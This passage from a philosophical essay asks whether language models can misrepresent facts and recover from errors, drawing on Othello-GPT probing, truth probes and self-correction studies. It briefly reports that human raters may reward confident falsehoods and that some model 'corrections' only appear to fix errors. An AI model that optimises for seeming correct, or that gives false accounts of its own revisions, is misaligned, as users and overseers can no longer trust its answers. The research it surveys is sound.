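According to Williams, training determines which task the model has. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, so the model's task is to predict text. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Williams argues that this second stage selects against false answers because they are false. So "Warsaw" would be an error only for a model that had been through both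 stages.

Human ratings may not supply the standard Williams needs. Raters reward what they believe, so raters who haven't heard about Kraków will reward "Warsaw". They may also reward a confident falsehood they can't check. The standard that ratings set could therefore be either "true" or "what raters take to be true". Millikan and Neander disagree about the frog for a similar reason.

Williams also allows that a pretrained model might represent the world as a means of predicting text. To continue a post by someone who is bad at geography, a model could start from a correct state about Canberra and then adjust its answer to "Sydney". It would then write a false sentence even though the state was correct. One could test for such states by changing a model's activations to match either real capitals or common word pairs more closely, and seeing which change improves its predictions more. The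 two differ for Australia, which people probably mention alongside Sydney more often than Canberra. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that moving activations away from cities' true locations made models worse at naming the cities' countries, but they didn't compare this with the effect of disrupting word statistics.

The board game Othello makes a simpler test because the list of moves fully determines the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules. Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that 99.99% of its moves were legal. A version trained without a quarter of the possible games still reached 99.98%, which memorising games could hardly explain. A separate classifier used the model's activations to identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When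 the experimenters edited the activations to match a different board, the model's moves changed to suit that board.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use the Othello case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have placed on representation. The case is good evidence that a model can represent something its training never described. But the moves determine everything about an Othello board, whereas if Poland later moved its capital, a model could not learn this from old text.

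### An error inside the network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions that Harding proposed earlier. An activation pattern represents a property in a task only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

In one example, a network receives two pairs of pictures and has to output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. A simple circuit could do this by checking whether each pair matches and comparing the results. Researchers can test whether a trained network works this way by switching its state for the second pair from "same" to "different" and seeing whether its final answer changes.

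Suppose a network behaves like this circuit except that one mismatched pair puts it into its "same" state. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair. But a more complicated circuit with the exception built in would describe the network perfectly, and under that description it makes no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, since the state could mean either "same" or "same, or this particular pair".

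Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons to prefer the simpler circuit. It may be more useful for prediction, or a larger system may treat the network's answer as an error and tend to correct it, as in Buckner's theory. A finished model on its own has no larger system to correct it. Simplicity is also an uncertain guide, because the simplest account of the frog's state may be that it means "small dark moving thing".

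Correlations between activations and the world can't settle the matter, as Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They are replying to the hypothesis that large models develop similar activation patterns because they all approximate the same reality. Finding the same correlation in two models doesn't distinguish content from error in either, because models that learned from similar text could easily share their mistakes.

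Yetman would drop Harding's third condition, that a representation must be able to misrepresent, because inaccuracy needn't cause failure. Someone whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways can still cross the city by highway. But the map is wrong about the side streets, so it isn't an example of a representation that can't be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant because any state that represents truth could mark a false claim as true. That is correct, but someone first has to show that the state represents truth.

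### What a finished model lacks

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* adds a condition much like Bickhard's, that failures register within the system's own organisation. In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) describe a network that has learned to estimate people's ages from photographs by looking for wrinkles. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, they say, it makes no mistake from its own perspective, because it was only detecting wrinkles and the wrinkles are there. Someone who takes white grains for salt is different, because she expects them to taste salty and can find out that they don't.

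A language model is somewhere between the two. Like the age network, it computes each output in a single pass. But its output then becomes part of its input, along with whatever the user types, so later text in a conversation can conflict with earlier text.

Asking a related question gives the model a second route, of a sort, to the same fact. If it says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a user can ask where Australia's parliament meets, and the model may answer "Canberra". But both answers come from the same training text, and an error common in that text could affect both, so their agreement would be only weak evidence that they are correct.

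Error detection mostly happens during training, when a program measures the difference between each prediction and the actual next token. That program doesn't run when the finished model is in use. A surprising message from a user still changes the model's activations and therefore what it writes next, but nothing has to mark the earlier prediction as a failure.

A model's weights also change only in training. *ScRPO* (2025) describes a method that uses rewards in training to teach a model when and how to correct itself. Once the weights are fixed, a model may change its answer about Australia's capital from Sydney to Canberra when one user corrects it, and then answer Sydney to the next user.

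Buckner's theory therefore applies more easily to a model in training than to a finished one. On this theory, a state's content depends on what the state is coming to track as the system learns from its errors. In pretraining, a state that the model uses for "capital of Australia" may be coming to track "the city that writers of this kind call the capital". After training, this learning stops, so the state is no longer coming to track anything. A function-based theorist, unlike someone who relies only on present dispositions, can say that the finished model keeps the contents it acquired in training, just as Henry Molaison kept his old concepts after his operation.

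Developers could resume training a model, and a defender of the recovery requirement might count this as the model's ability to recover. But a person's capacity to learn belongs to her own brain, while the training program is separate from the model and the developers may never run it again. Users' complaints may instead help to train the next version. If that version is a new network, its better answers don't mean that the old model has recovered from its errors.

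When a model writes, "I was wrong. The capital is Canberra," that is weak evidence that it understands anything about error, because people often write such things after someone corrects them, and a good predictor of text would do the same. It would be better evidence if the model gave up wrong answers and kept right ones when someone merely asked it to think again.

### Second thoughts without outside help

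Early experiments of this kind were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. Nobody told the models whether they had been right. After two rounds of review, accuracy had fallen:

| Model | Questions | First answer | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | school arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% |
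| GPT-4 | school arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% |

Earlier studies had reported that models improved their answers by revising them, but those studies used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy in arithmetic rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Stopping the model once it had a right answer prevented it from changing that answer.

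Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same questions twice, the second time with an earlier answer to reconsider. In one task, with 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the five main models' accuracy barely changed. Two newer models did slightly worse on the second attempt; GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

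Yet the five models changed their wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones. It may seem odd that this didn't help. Let *a* be the proportion of first answers that are right. Suppose the model changes a right answer with probability *r* and a wrong one with probability *w*, and that a changed wrong answer becomes right with probability *c*. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − *a*) · *w* · *c* > *a* · *r*

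If 80% of first answers are right and the model picks at random among the three remaining options, so that *c* is 1/3, its accuracy improves only if it changes wrong answers at more than 12 times the rate it changes right ones. A model can therefore be fairly good at detecting its errors and still become less accurate by trying to correct them.

*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) identifies finding errors, not fixing them, as the main difficulty. Tao and colleagues tested this by telling models whether each answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct one. Guessing at random among the other three options would fix a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large fixed only 17% each, so for some models, learning that an answer is wrong isn't nearly enough to correct it.

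Tao and colleagues conclude that a model can't become less uncertain about an answer by revising it without outside information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the experiment had no more information than the models and still improved. Thinking longer can reveal what follows from information one already has.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that reviewing their own answers helps models too, if the answers are easy to check. In one test, the model has to make each letter in a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", true or false so that the whole formula is true. A solution to a long formula can be very hard to find but is simple to check. Reviewing answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94% and Mistral Large's from 35% to 65%, and none of the five models changed more than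 about 2% of its answers from right to wrong.

On a very difficult multiple-choice exam, the gains were smaller and less convincing. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11% to 13.5%, but it changed most of its right answers to wrong ones (8.5 of the 11 percentage points) and a larger number of wrong answers to right ones. It seems to have been answering the questions afresh more than finding its mistakes.

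The logical formulas show that even a model without tools can check some answers against the things they are about, because the whole formula is in its input. It can do the same for a sum or an Othello position, but not for the capital of Poland.

*Reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before they answer, often seem to correct themselves. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 worked solutions from each of eight such models. After a model reached its first answer, more than 90% of its later checks left that answer unchanged. The checks took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

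However, this count leaves out errors a model corrected before reaching its first answer. *FoE* (2026) classifies reasoning models' attempts to deal with errors, and reports that 67% of the attempts in first solutions fixed the error, while 32% only appeared to. In later solutions, real corrections were no longer the most common kind of attempt. So these models may do much of their useful correcting early.

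Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on solutions containing different amounts of checking. The models that saw the most checking scored about 4 points higher than those that saw the least, but nearly all of the gain came from getting the first answer right more often, and very little from correcting mistakes.

### A signal of falsity or of unusual text?

A model's activations might also indicate that an answer is probably false, even if the model doesn't change the answer. Researchers look for such a signal with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read those activations. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, with reported average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes of this kind often failed on statements containing "not". A probe that classifies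 "Paris is in France" correctly but gets "Paris is not in France" wrong is probably detecting something other than truth.

A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be tracking how unusual the text is, since false statements are often ones that people seldom write. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this in *The Geometry of Truth* by training some probes to tell true statements from false ones and others to tell likely text from unlikely text. The likelihood probes generally did badly at identifying truths, especially where the true statements were less likely than the false ones. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true by changing its activations along the direction they had found. So at least some models have a signal they can use that doesn't just track how common a statement is.

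But the signal could still mean something other than "false". Here are three possibilities, and when each would make the signal correct:

| Statement | "false" | "unusual text" | "reliable writers reject this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicago is in Peru." | correct | correct | correct |
| "Chicago is not in Peru." | error | correct | error |
| "People use only a tenth of their brains." | correct | error | correct |
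| "Warsaw is the capital of Poland," after an unreported move to Kraków | correct | error | error |

Experiments can use statements like the second and third to separate the middle column from the other two. Only the last row separates "false" from "reliable writers reject this". A text-only model with fixed weights can't respond to that difference, because its weights and the user's question are the same whether or not Poland has moved its capital.

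The argument from recovery implies that such a signal can't mean "false" unless it separates the two somewhere else. It might do so for sums nobody has written down, because no writer has accepted or rejected them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes that a genuine representation of truth should work uniformly across subjects. If one signal picked out both wrong sums and wrong capitals, it would be natural to read it as "false". The signal could then be wrong about Warsaw, because its meaning would come from cases the model can check.

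The tendency to change wrong answers more often than right ones is weaker evidence of such a signal. A model may have given its wrong answers lower probabilities, which would make them more likely to change on a second attempt. Tao and colleagues also found that the tendency nearly disappeared when models estimated film reviewers' ratings.

### Code, search and proof checkers

Many current models are much less isolated than this. They can run programs, search the web and send proofs to software that checks every step. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) distinguishes outside feedback of this kind, which can come from sources of knowledge, tools or evaluation measures, from feedback that a model generates itself. Each tool can reveal different errors:

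| Tool | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| running code | a program that crashes or fails a test | a test that checks the wrong thing |
| web search | a fact that is out of date or wrong | an error that many pages have copied |
| proof checker | a step that doesn't follow | a formal statement that doesn't say what the user meant |

These tools provide a second route and a way to detect failure. A search engine returns only more text, but the text can be newer than the model's training data. If an official notice about Kraków is online, the model may find it. Besides showing that a program is wrong, a failed test can show which input caused the failure and what the program did with it.

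Tools also let a model revise its answer, but they don't change its weights. Unless the model keeps notes or its developers retrain it, it may start with "Warsaw" as its answer in the next conversation and have to look up the capital again. Using a tool also doesn't prove that a model understands it was wrong, since a thermostat can respond to a reading without understanding it.

A model often has to choose which test to run and work out from the result what to change. This makes it more like Burge's patient with arthritis, though one could object that the tool is doing the recovering, like the biologist with the flashing light.

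If a state's content depends partly on the ability to recover from error, switching off web search could change what a model's states mean. The model would have the same weights and the same activations when answering the same question, but its answer "Warsaw" would be a mistake about Poland with search on and a correct prediction of text with search off. That is as hard to believe as the claim that owning a ruler changes what a person's visual system represents.

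Tools more plausibly provide evidence about contents the model already has. Suppose a model answers "Warsaw", finds the notice about Kraków and changes its answer. Most people still write "Warsaw", so if the model's state had been about what people write, the notice would have been no reason to change. But training may have made the model repeat whatever its search results contain. One could test this by giving it both the real notice and a forged one from an unreliable website that names Gdańsk, and checking whether it still answers "Kraków".
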